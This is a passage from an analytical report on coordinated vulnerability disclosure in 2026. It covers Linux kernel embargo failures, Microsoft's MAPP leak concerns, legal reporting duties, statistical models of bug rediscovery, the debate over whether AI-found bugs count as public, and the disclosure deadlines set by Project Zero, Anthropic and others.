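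When Theori published, Red Hat, Ubuntu, SUSE and Amazon Linux had no fixed packages for their affected versions. The fix existed for recent kernels, but many distributions ship older ones and have to adapt each change to them. Debian's volunteers sent out an update on the evening of 30 April, about nine hours after a suitable kernel release appeared. With a few days' warning, they could probably have had the update ready when Theori published.

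### Dirty Frag

A week later, distributors did get private notice of Dirty Frag, but only four hours before full publication. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported two related flaws to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April. He also sent patches to the public mailing list for Linux networking code, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*. On 7 May at 15:01 UTC, he sent the details to linux-distros and proposed a five-day embargo. At 18:59 he published everything because someone else had released an exploit for one of the flaws.

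A leak from the private list isn't needed to explain what happened, although it looked at first as though there had been one. The public fix and a public remark about it were enough. SiCk, who wrote one of the public exploits, denied that there was a leak in a message that James (2026) quoted and thanked him for in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*. SiCk wrote that he had no contact with anyone in the embargo and didn't know about the planned date. He had read the fix in a public code repository after Brad Spengler, another security researcher, publicly remarked on its resemblance to Copy Fail, and then built an exploit from it. This is SiCk's own account, and it covers only his own exploit.

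The problem came from the order in which people were notified. Openwall normally treats a flaw as public once its fix is in a public repository, but it makes an exception for the kernel because many kernel fixes are developed in the open. Distributors therefore started work after attackers could have started, and the embargo kept secret only Kim's explanation of what was already visible in the code.

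By 8 May, AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had published patches and workarounds, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag*. Red Hat was speeding up its patches, and SUSE, Debian, Fedora and Amazon Linux were still preparing theirs. Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Dirty Frag*, wrote that morning that the latest stable kernels fixed the first flaw, but that no released kernel fixed the second. Kim's reliable attack needed both flaws, so the partial fix probably helped, but distributors still had to write or borrow a patch for the second.

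Another kernel embargo failed within four hours on 15 May. After that, the arrangement worked better. From late May to October, Openwall recorded 11 more reports listed under the kernel. They stayed private for two to seven days, and none came out more than a few hours early. Even Qualys used the list again in July, for a flaw in the XFS file system, and that embargo lasted almost a week.

### Security companies and the Microsoft programme

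Companies that make antivirus software, firewalls and intrusion detection systems can't repair someone else's product, but if they know about a flaw in advance, they can write rules that recognise an attack and switch them on when the patch comes out. This protects customers who need weeks to install the patch. Telling these companies early carries a high risk, because a good detection rule requires detailed knowledge of the attack, which would also help someone carry it out.

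Members of the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) sign a non-disclosure agreement and typically receive details of vulnerabilities two weeks before Patch Tuesday, Microsoft's monthly release of fixes, according to a Register report excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code*. For some flaws, members also received proof-of-concept code.

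In July 2025 attackers broke into servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at dozens of government agencies and companies. The researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa had demonstrated the underlying flaws at a hacking contest in Berlin in May. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reports that Microsoft notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and that the first known attacks also came on 7 July. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative thought someone in the programme had probably used the information to build an exploit. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* reports that Microsoft attributed the attacks to groups including Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, which are both linked to China.

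The timing suggests a leak but doesn't prove one. Microsoft's first patch came out on 8 July, so the earliest attackers can't have worked from it. If they had inside information, it more likely came from the notices of 24 June or 3 July than from the one sent on the day of the attacks, because an exploit takes time to prepare. But the attackers could also have found the flaws themselves, or obtained them from someone else who knew. Others who knew included Microsoft, the researcher and the organisers of the contest, for whom Childs works. Microsoft investigated whether there had been a leak and has not publicly identified a member as the source.

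Microsoft changed the programme anyway. It now limits access for members in "countries where they’re required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", a spokesman said in Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025) explains that those companies receive a general written description instead of proof-of-concept code. They can still prepare some protection for their customers, while anyone who obtains the description has more work to do before attacking. Withholding the code slows attackers less now that AI models can write exploits, and the change doesn't address leaks from companies in other countries. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, notes that Microsoft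 had already expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, in 2012 for breaking its non-disclosure agreement.

### Whether private lists should exist

Greg Kroah-Hartman thinks early-notice lists should not exist. Linux runs on phones, servers, cars and industrial equipment, so he sees no fair way to choose who hears first. If Debian is on the list, Android manufacturers, hospitals and every government could ask why they are not, and telling them all would amount to publication. He also argues that all such lists leak, because no government would tolerate a private store of undisclosed flaws that it could not see. He would rather fix each bug quickly, release the fix and have everyone install the latest stable kernel. When someone called the kernel's process hostile after Copy Fail, he asked whether they meant hostile to "distros that do not follow the stable kernel releases."

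He also gives a practical reason. Kernel developers fix so many bugs that they often don't know which ones an attacker could use. He wrote that Copy Fail had looked special only after Theori published its exploit. This argument is less convincing for Copy Fail, because the security team had received that exploit with the report.

Distributors reply that their customers can't follow his advice. A new stable kernel appears about once a week, and few companies can restart every important machine that often. They pay a distributor to maintain an older kernel, adding only the fixes that matter. An earlier edition of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* said that distributions need some time to test a patch and will generally ask for at least a few days. In the same message in which it gave up on the list, Qualys still called contacting it "clearly beneficial", because members had reviewed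 and tested the patches and prepared their updates in advance. After Copy Fail, Solar Designer asked only for a direct warning about a week before publication, and never more than 14 days, for the few flaws that the kernel team knows will attract attention.

The current edition of the kernel's rules now permits an embargo of up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that vendors can test and roll out a fix. Reporters should contact linux-distros only after the maintainers have accepted a fix. The two groups still start the embargo at different times, the kernel when a fix is ready and linux-distros when the first message reaches its list. Under the kernel's rules, reporters should now also treat any bug found with AI as already public, which leaves distributors no private period for those bugs.

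Openwall's record does not support the idea that every list leaks in a way that helps attackers at large. Only about five of the 139 embargoes in 2026 ended a day or more before the date first proposed, and at least one of those, Dirty Frag, can be explained without a leak. But Kroah-Hartman's deeper worry is that a member could quietly pass reports to an intelligence service, and the record can't rule that out because it would leave no trace there.

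The fairness argument proves less than he wants. A list that leaves out many deserving organisations can still protect most users of the large distributions, and those left out are not much worse off if the embargo lasts only a few days. A leak about a kernel bug also reveals less than usual, because the fix is often already public. Telling distributors a few days early therefore seems worth the risk when the flaw is serious, a fix exists and somebody plans to publish an exploit. It probably isn't worth the effort for an ordinary kernel bug.

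### Governments and the duty to report

A government told early about a flaw can protect its own networks and warn hospitals, banks and power companies, but its intelligence service may also want to use the flaw. Finders can usually choose whether to tell a government, while vendors are increasingly required to by law.

| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's regulation on vulnerabilities in network products |
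|---|---|---|
| Duty applies from | 11 September 2026 | 1 September 2021 |
| Who must report | Manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU | Companies that supply hardware and software in China |
| Trigger | Reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited a flaw in the product | Learning of a flaw in the product, exploited or not |
| Deadline | An early warning within 24 hours of learning of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Two days |
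| Recipient | The national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single platform | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |

The European reporting duty doesn't apply to most AI findings, because a vendor has to report a flaw only if it learns that somebody has used it in an attack. A working exploit in a laboratory doesn't count. Manufacturers must also tell affected users about an exploited flaw and, where necessary, what they can do about it. In 2023, while the law was being negotiated, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that it would give many government agencies access to unpatched flaws. The final text lets a national team delay, on security grounds, passing a report to its counterparts. Limiting the duty to exploited flaws also reduces the harm, since at least one attacker already knows about them, but a leak from the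 reporting platform could still expose them to others before a fix exists.

China's rule is much broader, because it covers flaws that no attacker has found. It also prohibits people from giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's supplier. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. One of the company's engineers had reported a severe flaw in the logging library Log4j to its developers at the Apache Software Foundation, but the company had not promptly told the ministry.

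A finder who reports a flaw in a Chinese company's product should therefore assume that the Chinese state will have the details two days after the company does. If vendors elsewhere have the same flaw, the finder can reduce their exposure by waiting until those vendors' fixes are nearly ready before telling the Chinese company. That company's customers will then have less time to prepare and may be the last to get a patch.

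## Estimating whether someone else will find the same vulnerability

An embargo is worth keeping only while attackers are unlikely to find the flaw themselves. The chance that they will find it during a 90-day embargo depends on the rate of rediscovery, which researchers have tried to measure since at least 2005.

### A simple model

Suppose that someone else has the same small chance, λ (lambda), of finding the flaw on each day. The chance that nobody finds it on a given day is 1 − λ. The chance that nobody finds it for T days in a row is (1 − λ) multiplied by itself T times, which is very close to e^(−λT) when λ is small. The chance of rediscovery within T days is therefore:

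1 − e^(−λT)

One measured rate of rediscovery is enough to calculate λ. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 report from the US research institute RAND, estimates that outsiders find 5.7% of a stock of secret vulnerabilities in a year. That gives a λ of about 0.00016 per day and a 1.4% chance of rediscovery within 90 days.

If, for illustration, others find a third of bugs again within 30 days, λ is about 0.0135, or 84 times as high. A bug then has a two-thirds chance of staying secret in each 30-day period. Its chance of staying secret for all three periods in 90 days is about 30%, so its chance of rediscovery is about 70%.

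| Length of embargo | Chance of rediscovery at 5.7% a year | Chance if others find a third within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.1% | 9% |
| 14 days | 0.2% | 17% |
| 30 days | 0.5% | 33% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 70% |

Even at the higher rate, probably no one else will find a given flaw during a week's embargo. Frequent rediscovery is a much stronger argument against keeping a flaw secret for months than against keeping it secret for a few days.

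The table gives the chance that anybody finds the flaw, including the many people who would report it. If there were one attacker for every 20 finders who report (an invented ratio), the chance that an attacker finds the flaw within 90 days would be about 6% at the higher rediscovery rate. Nobody knows the real ratio, so even a precise rediscovery rate would leave the danger to users uncertain.

### The 2017 estimates

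RAND based its estimate on 207 exploits and their vulnerabilities, with data from 2002 to 2016. They belonged to a private research group, code-named BUSBY, that RAND treated as a stand-in for a nation state. RAND divided the period into equal intervals and measured what share of the group's vulnerabilities had become public by the end of each one. It then removed those vulnerabilities and added new discoveries before measuring the next interval. The median share across the one-year intervals was 5.7%.

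The estimated chance of rediscovery depends heavily on the length of the interval. With 90-day intervals, RAND measured 0.87%, below the 1.4% that a constant rate of 5.7% a year would give. Over the full 14 years, it measured 40%, compared with 56% at that constant rate.

Even the annual figure of 5.7% may be too low for a newly found flaw. Ablon also estimated that a quarter of flaws became public within about 18 months, which is roughly 17% a year, or nearly 5% in 90 days. The 5.7% is likely lower because it covers the group's whole stock, including old flaws that had already stayed secret for years and were probably harder to find.

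RAND could compare the group's stock only with public knowledge. If a foreign intelligence service had found the same flaw and kept it secret, the data would show no rediscovery. Ablon acknowledges that comparing several private collections would have been better, and warns against applying the results to different kinds of data.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rate by counting duplicate reports. They examined 2,679 vulnerabilities, mostly of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL. At least two parties had reported 340 of them, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, but that was two flaws out of 57, and the project's records were incomplete. The records listed only one of Heartbleed's two independent finders, so the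 count left out the best-known rediscovery of the period.

In this data, rediscovery slowed sharply after the first month. Other people had reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws again within one month, 9.5% within three months and 10.2% within a year. A constant rate based on the one-year figure would predict only 2.6% after 90 days. The slowdown is partly an artefact, because few people report a flaw once a patch is out. But the early figures are what matter for an embargo, and an annual average can badly understate the risk in the first weeks.

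Duplicate counts can also be too high. In the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues relied on labels in Chrome's bug tracker that included automatically generated duplicates and repeat reports from the same person. Removing these and gaining access to more records lowered their Chrome estimate by about three percentage points.

The two studies disagree largely because they looked at different bugs. RAND studied bugs held by specialists who wanted flaws they could use in attacks, whereas Herr and colleagues studied serious bugs that people had reported to vendors. Easier bugs probably attract more finders. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, are consistent with this, since researchers rediscovered 16.9% of flaws in its most severe category and 28.1% in the next. Neither study measured how often attackers find a reported flaw while the vendor is still fixing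 it, which is the figure that would most help a finder choose an embargo.

### Duplicate reports in 2026

Maintainers now describe much more frequent rediscovery. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on the oss-security mailing list, Bagnall (2026) says the developers of Samba, free software for sharing files between Linux and Windows computers, see "maybe a third" of valid security bugs reported more than once. This is an impression, not a count, and he doesn't say how far apart the reports arrived, so it can't be used to calculate λ.

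In the same discussion, Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same Linux kernel issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. A week later, in *Documentation*, a thread about the kernel's reporting rules, Tarreau (2026) reported about one duplicate a day over the previous week, with two duplicates for some bugs. Neither developer gave the total number of reports, so these accounts show that quick rediscovery is common but not what share of bugs it affects.

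Simon Kelley had a similar experience as the maintainer of dnsmasq, a program that provides network addresses and looks up site names, often on home routers. On 11 May he announced fixes for six serious flaws, in a message that Coopersmith (2026) forwarded in *dnsmasq vulnerabilities, including attacker DNS redirect, privilege escalation, and heap manipulation*. Kelley wrote that he had spent much of the previous two months handling reports and weeding out duplicates ("so many duplicates!"). CERT/CC's note on the flaws, by Cullen and Jaconski, lists four separate reporters for one flaw, two for another, and one for each of the other four. So people rediscovered two of the six flaws, although the result could easily have been different in such a small sample.

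About a third of the flaws found in OpenAI's kernel run were already under public discussion (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*). This is the overlap at one point in time, not a ten-day rediscovery rate, because some of the discussions may have started before the run. Counting public discussions would also miss any flaw that someone had reported privately or was keeping for an attack.

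OpenAI found a Firefox vulnerability while testing GPT-5.5 for safety, and other people may have known about it without reporting it. Mozilla patched the flaw two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that rewards working attacks. OpenAI writes that the patch prompted the withdrawal of five of the six registered Firefox entries. If those entries depended on the flaw, as the withdrawals suggest, up to five teams had found it and were saving it for the contest, so Mozilla would have seen no duplicate reports from them.

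### What duplicate counts leave out

Maintainers learn of a duplicate discovery only if the second finder reports it. Criminals and intelligence services don't report the flaws they find, so often more people know about a flaw than have reported it. A quick fix also prevents later rediscoveries, so they are never counted.

Bug tracker records can understate how many vulnerabilities two tools could both find. Project Zero saw this when it compared Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, a conventional fuzzer. Both are automated tools that search V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) reports 45 vulnerabilities from Big Sleep and 37 from Fuzzilli between April and September 2026, with a 25% overlap in the bugs reported. The team then ran dedicated experiments to see which vulnerabilities reported since 2023 both methods could find, and estimated the overlap at roughly 60%.

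The tools' schedules probably explain part of the gap. Fuzzilli usually starts testing new code within hours, while Big Sleep runs once a day. If Fuzzilli finds a bug first and an engineer fixes it before Big Sleep's next run, Big Sleep can't report it. The tracker can also fail to match two reports of the same bug because the crashes look slightly different. Maintainers who measure rediscovery from their inbox face much the same problems.

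The overlap in bug reporters' findings may overstate how often attackers find the same bugs. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) attributes curl's duplicate reports to more than one person running the same tools. People who use the same model with similar prompts on the same popular project are likely to get similar results. An attacker who uses a different model or targets neglected software may find different bugs.

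The security company Echo compared what three models found in the same three open-source projects, using the same instructions and checks. The models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. After Echo removed repeats and false positives, 121 potential issues remained. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that only one of these was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and 100 were found by just one.

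Rediscovery looks more common when measured from a finder's position. The three models made 143 discoveries: 100 of issues that only one model found, 40 of issues that two models found, and three of the one issue that all three found. At least one other model found the same issue in 43 of these cases, so a finder using one of these models would have had about a 30% chance of sharing a given discovery, even with only two other searchers.

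Real projects attract many more searches. If a single search has a 5% chance of turning up a particular flaw, two people who each search once will seldom both find it, but 50 independent searches have a 92% chance of finding it at least once. So any two searches can have little overlap even when maintainers receive as many duplicates as they describe. Echo sells help with vulnerable software and benefits from the message that one model isn't enough, but its counts are still useful evidence about individual searches.

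Hints about a flaw raise the rate further. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit before a patch was public, when he knew only "roughly what it was about". With such a hint, agents don't have to search a whole program for any kind of mistake. A flaw's λ can jump the day someone mentions the affected component, as it probably did for Dirty Frag when a researcher commented on the public fix. This is another reason to leave details out of an advance warning, as wolfSSL did before the curl release.

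### Whether AI-found bugs are already public

On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley started the oss-security discussion by asking whether embargoes still made sense. The open-source projects he works on were receiving a constant stream of AI-assisted reports. He also worried that AI services train on their users' prompts, so a model might learn about an embargoed flaw from one user and reveal it to another. He was tempted to assume that others could trivially find any flaw discovered with a language model, and to stop embargoing such flaws.

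Dahlman (2026) replied the same day that training was unlikely to be the main problem, because the lists allow embargoes of at most 14 days and training a new model takes much longer. He thought the cost of finding the bug mattered more. Almost anyone could find a bug that a small free model finds on a home computer, but they may not be able to find one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. He also argued that dropping an embargo doesn't help get a fix written and slows maintainers down further by forcing them to interrupt other work.

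Others saw less reason to distinguish between easy and difficult discoveries. Jacob Bachmeyer argued that a model will give similar results to anyone who asks a similar question, so its findings should count as publicly known. Clemens Lang added that his project was receiving duplicate reports from independent groups during embargoes.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, proposed making this view a rule. In a 6 May message that Tarreau quotes, he wrote that "a 'security' bug that is found by AI is public". Kroah-Hartman agreed, citing the duplicates and his belief that AI companies feed the output of their models back into later ones. Dahlman's point about training times weakens the second reason for short embargoes, but not the first.

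Joshua Peisach objected that publishing a bug, even one that anyone could find, draws the attention of people who would never have searched for it. Tarreau answered that the kernel team was seeing duplicate reports every day, and that criminals had probably known about some of these bugs for weeks or months. He had also asked a model running on his own computer to look for one class of bug throughout the kernel's networking code, and it had found a recently published flaw without further hints.

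Tarreau's evidence shows that several people can find the same bug quickly, but not how many attackers have done so, which is the subject of Peisach's objection. Tarreau accepted part of that objection in practice, since he wanted people to stop publishing working exploits because unskilled attackers do the most damage and depend on code others have written.

The Linux kernel documentation for version 7.1 says that anyone who used AI assistance to identify a bug "must treat it as public", because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. It tells reporters to send the description to a public list but keep the reproducer private, and to mention that maintainers can ask for it.

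The rule makes no exception for a finding that took an unusually capable model or a large budget. It clearly fits the 299 flaws from OpenAI's kernel run that people were already discussing. There was no public sign that anyone else knew about the other 649. Some of those may well have been known privately, but an attacker could have learned something new from a public report of one. The kernel project loses less from such a rule than most projects would, because it already develops many of its fixes in public.

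Similar views have spread beyond the kernel. In May, Coopersmith (2026) told the list that the maintainers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three widely used programs for looking up internet names, appeared to see little point in such embargoes.

*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) made the argument more general. Filippo Valsorda used to lead the security team for the programming language Go. He told new members to treat vulnerability reports differently from other feedback, because a researcher who reported a flaw privately gave them insight into the code and time to ship a fix before attackers had an exploit, both of which were scarce. He thinks neither is scarce now, because maintainers can run a model themselves and attackers "can ask their own LLM" without waiting for anyone to publish. The difficult part is working out which of the model's findings are real.

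Valsorda writes that attackers probably face the same difficulty in sorting findings. If so, this counts against his conclusion, because a confirmed public report saves them that work. In Echo's test, the models produced 446 raw findings for the 121 issues that survived checking, and an attacker would have to do similar filtering. Keeping a checked finding private denies attackers the result of the checks, even if their own output includes the raw finding. Valsorda also concedes that not everyone can run the best models yet, though he expected open models to catch up in one to three months.

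Bagnall thinks it has become more important to coordinate fixes so that everyone releases them at the same time, at least to protect against opportunistic attackers with little skill, because models also make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement. Samba was keeping much the same process while looking for ways to simplify it. Bagnall doubts that every project needs the same process, because some software updates itself and some takes months of planning to upgrade.

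Kelley acted on both arguments when he handled the dnsmasq bugs. He wrote that "long embargoes seem kind of pointless" when so many well-meaning people had found the same bugs, and that preparing a coordinated release takes a huge effort. He fixed most of the bugs in public straight away, but gave vendors private notice of the six most serious ones so that they could have updates ready. That seems the better policy for projects whose users depend on downstream updates. The duplicate findings of 2026 are good evidence that a bug won't stay secret for months, but a public notice may still help attackers.

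### Judging an individual finding

A finder can get a better estimate by testing each bug than by applying one rate to all of them. The test is to give a cheap, public model the same code, without naming the function or the type of mistake, and see whether it finds the flaw. If it does so in a few attempts, others probably can too. Failure is much weaker evidence that they can't. After 20 failed attempts, the chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit, and a popular project may face hundreds of attempts.

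Other people are less likely to find a flaw if finding it took a private model, a large budget or specialised hardware than if it appeared on the first run. More people search for bugs in widely used open-source code than in products whose code is secret. Any public hint, including a fix in a public repository, is a reason to expect someone else to find the flaw sooner.

A second report soon after the first is the most informative sign that others will find the same vulnerability. At RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, the chance of a duplicate within five days is less than one in a thousand. If others find a third of bugs within 30 days, that chance is about 6.5%, or some 80 times as high. The first finder usually can't see the second report, so the maintainer should tell each finder that the other exists, and all three should reconsider the publication date.

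## Setting the disclosure deadline

A disclosure deadline gives the vendor a reason to fix a flaw sooner, and it limits how long users can be exposed to a flaw they haven't been told about. But if the deadline passes without a fix, the finder publishes anyway, leaving users with a publicly described flaw and no update.

Publishing a flaw before the fix usually does the affected product's users more harm than waiting. Even if others rediscover a third of bugs within 30 days, an attacker has only about a 0.6% chance of finding a given flaw in any ten-day period, assuming for illustration that there is one attacker for every 20 finders who report. Publishing ten days before the fix tells every attacker about the flaw. Finders still publish because vendors would ignore a deadline that nobody enforced. The benefit is that vendors fix other flaws in time because they expect the finder to publish.

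Project Zero adopted deadlines after its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the date. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. By July 2025 the team had recorded 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline and published only 95 of them without a fix. It credits its policy with making one vendor respond 40% faster and another release security updates twice as often. The Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that acquires flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, says that cutting its deadline from 180 to 120 days reduced the time vendors took. Both organisations are judging their own rules, and vendors had other reasons to speed up in those years. The figures support having a deadline but don't show how long it should be.

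### Project Zero's rules

At first Project Zero made no allowance for a fix that was nearly ready. In January 2015 it published flaws in Microsoft's software two days before Microsoft had planned to fix them. Chris Betz, a senior director at Microsoft's Security Response Center, publicly criticised Google for it, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*. The following month Project Zero began offering a 14-day grace period to vendors that committed to releasing a fix in that time.

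Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws between February 2015 and July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and 238 more during the two-week grace period. The team published the remaining 60, about 3%, without a fix. If there had been no grace period and vendors had still released their fixes when they did, the team would have published 298 unfixed flaws, or 15%. The actual number would probably have been lower, because some vendors used the extra two weeks only because they were available.

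In 2021 Project Zero added a 30-day wait between a fix and the release of the vulnerability's details. Under this *90+30 policy*, if a patch came out on day 47, the details followed on day 77.

In 2025 the team also began a trial in which it announced each report within a week of making it, along with the date the deadline would expire. It wanted downstream companies to know a fix was coming so they could prepare to ship it. Project Zero argues that such a notice doesn't help attackers, since all complex software has vulnerabilities. That is reasonable for a product as large as Android, but naming a small library narrows an attacker's search much more.

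The policy of 13 November 2026, called "Full X", replaces all of these intervals with one. The team publishes X days after the report, whether or not a fix exists and whenever it came out. X is 90 now, falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Users therefore no longer get a fixed 30 days to install a patch. They get whatever remains of the X days when the patch comes out:

| Patch comes out on | Details under 90+30 | Full 90 | Full 60 | Full 30 |
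|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 30 days after the patch | 80 days after | 50 days after | 20 days after |
| Day 25 | 30 days after | 65 days after | 35 days after | 5 days after |
| Day 55 | 30 days after | 35 days after | 5 days after | 25 days before |
| Day 85 | 30 days after | 5 days after | 25 days before | 55 days before |

Full 90 is more lenient than the old rule for a vendor that releases its patch before day 60, while Full 30 is always stricter than the old rule. Silvanovich thinks the time between releasing a patch and publishing the details no longer matters much, because attackers can learn the same details from the patch.

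She gives a practical reason for ending the grace period. Each extension required a conversation with the vendor, and the team now reports too many flaws to negotiate over each one. She wants a rule that both sides can automate. For the same reason, the team will no longer decide before publishing whether a flaw counts as fixed. Deciding often took several exchanges with the vendor, and it's getting harder as vendors try other remedies, such as temporarily switching off the faulty code. The team will still record whether a fix exists.

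Three exceptions remain. If attackers are already using a flaw, Google's separate policy sets a seven-day deadline. The team may publish early if someone else has made the details public, and will do so if the vendor asks.

A fixed 30-day deadline will be awkward for vendors that release updates monthly. Microsoft's Patch Tuesday falls on the second Tuesday of the month, so releases are either 28 or 35 days apart. If Project Zero reports a flaw ten days before a Patch Tuesday, Microsoft must either finish the fix in those ten days or release an unscheduled update to meet the deadline, because the following Patch Tuesday comes on day 38 at the earliest. The deadline may be partly intended to encourage vendors to release updates more often, but their customers would then have to install them more often too.

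### Whether severe flaws should have shorter deadlines

Project Zero applies the same deadline to every flaw. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do to users but not how likely attackers are to find it. A vendor may decide that its users can tolerate a minor flaw for a while, she writes, but the flaw is just as available to attackers in the meantime.

Her argument considers the chance of discovery but not the harm that follows, and the danger to users depends on both. Even so, severity doesn't clearly favour a shorter deadline, because a more severe flaw increases the danger of both a long secret period and publication without a fix. The better reason to consider severity is that it helps a vendor decide which of several flaws to repair first. Project Zero has less need to rank flaws this way than most finders, since it reports only flaws that it considers serious.

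Anthropic reports a wider range of flaws and does take severity into account, so somebody has to decide the rating. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company generally defers to the maintainer when the two disagree. Maintainers rate far fewer findings high or critical than Claude does. If their ratings replaced Claude's, about 40% of the findings that both have rated would move to the longer deadline. A maintainer short of time therefore has a reason to call a flaw medium. A wrong rating does only modest harm, because it changes the deadline by just 15 days.

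### Anthropic's new deadlines

Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set out shorter deadlines for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. Reports already open on that date keep their old deadlines.

| | Reports before 1 January 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
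| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Deadline if attackers are using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |
| Silence before Anthropic turns to a coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

A vendor making progress as the deadline approaches can ask for 14 more days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic may grant either request but doesn't promise to. A cooperative vendor with a critical flaw may therefore have 44 days, while one that never answers has 30.

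Like Project Zero, Anthropic argues that a reported flaw is now less likely to stay secret. It says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no rate. It also notes that models can help with fixes, though a vendor still has to test a patch and get it to users, which may take most of the 30 days.

The rule on silence gives a vendor more time to respond than government agencies recommend, which is a set period such as two to three business days to acknowledge a report, according to TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*. If Anthropic turns to a coordinator on day 15 of a 30-day deadline, the coordinator has only 15 days to find someone responsible and get a critical flaw fixed.

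Anthropic's wording leaves some doubt about what it will publish when a patch comes out. Under one clause, it will share "details" at the deadline or when a patch is released, whichever comes first. Under another, it will wait 30 days after a patch before publishing "full technical details". Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found the same conflict in the older version, which had a 45-day wait. Anthropic probably means that it will name the project and the type of flaw first and explain how to trigger the flaw later. A maintainer should ask Anthropic what it will publish first, because even the name of the faulty component can help an attacker.

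The new deadlines also don't cover AI findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not say which deadline those findings follow. Of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported by 2 November 2026, it had sent 3,225 directly to maintainers without an outside firm's check. If no person at Anthropic had reviewed those either, nearly two-thirds of its reports so far would be of the kind that the new deadlines leave out. Treating unreviewed findings differently makes sense because a public list of them would include many false ones, but maintainers need to know whether a deadline applies.

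### Terms of the other main policies

CERT/CC has had a 45-day rule since 2000 (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes with or without a patch but will negotiate the date when necessary. Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* allows 120 days, the longest of the fixed deadlines. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no fixed deadline.

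| Finder | Time for a fix | Extra time | If the vendor doesn't answer | Publication after a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, then 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 | Rare exceptions | Publishes on the same date | On the same date, however early the fix |
| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | 14 days on request, if the vendor is making progress | Turns to a coordinator after 15 days and keeps the deadline | Full details generally 30 days after the patch |
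| CERT/CC | 45 days | Negotiable, especially if a standard must change | Publishes on the same date | On the same date, unless negotiated |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | Only in rare circumstances | May publish 15 business days after first contact | No set interval |
| OpenAI | No set limit | Not applicable | May publish or inform an agency | Usually when the vendor consents |

The Zero Day Initiative can wait four months partly because it may send Trend Micro's customers protective filters on the day it tells the vendor. Other users don't have that protection during the wait. If the deadline passes without a fix or a reasonable explanation, the Zero Day Initiative publishes a limited advisory that includes ways to reduce the risk. It gives vendors less time when an earlier patch was faulty: 30 days for a critical flaw that attackers are using or about to use, 60 for other serious flaws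 that the first patch partly blocks, and 90 for the rest. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* similarly sets a 120-day deadline and lets the company give customers details before a patch exists.

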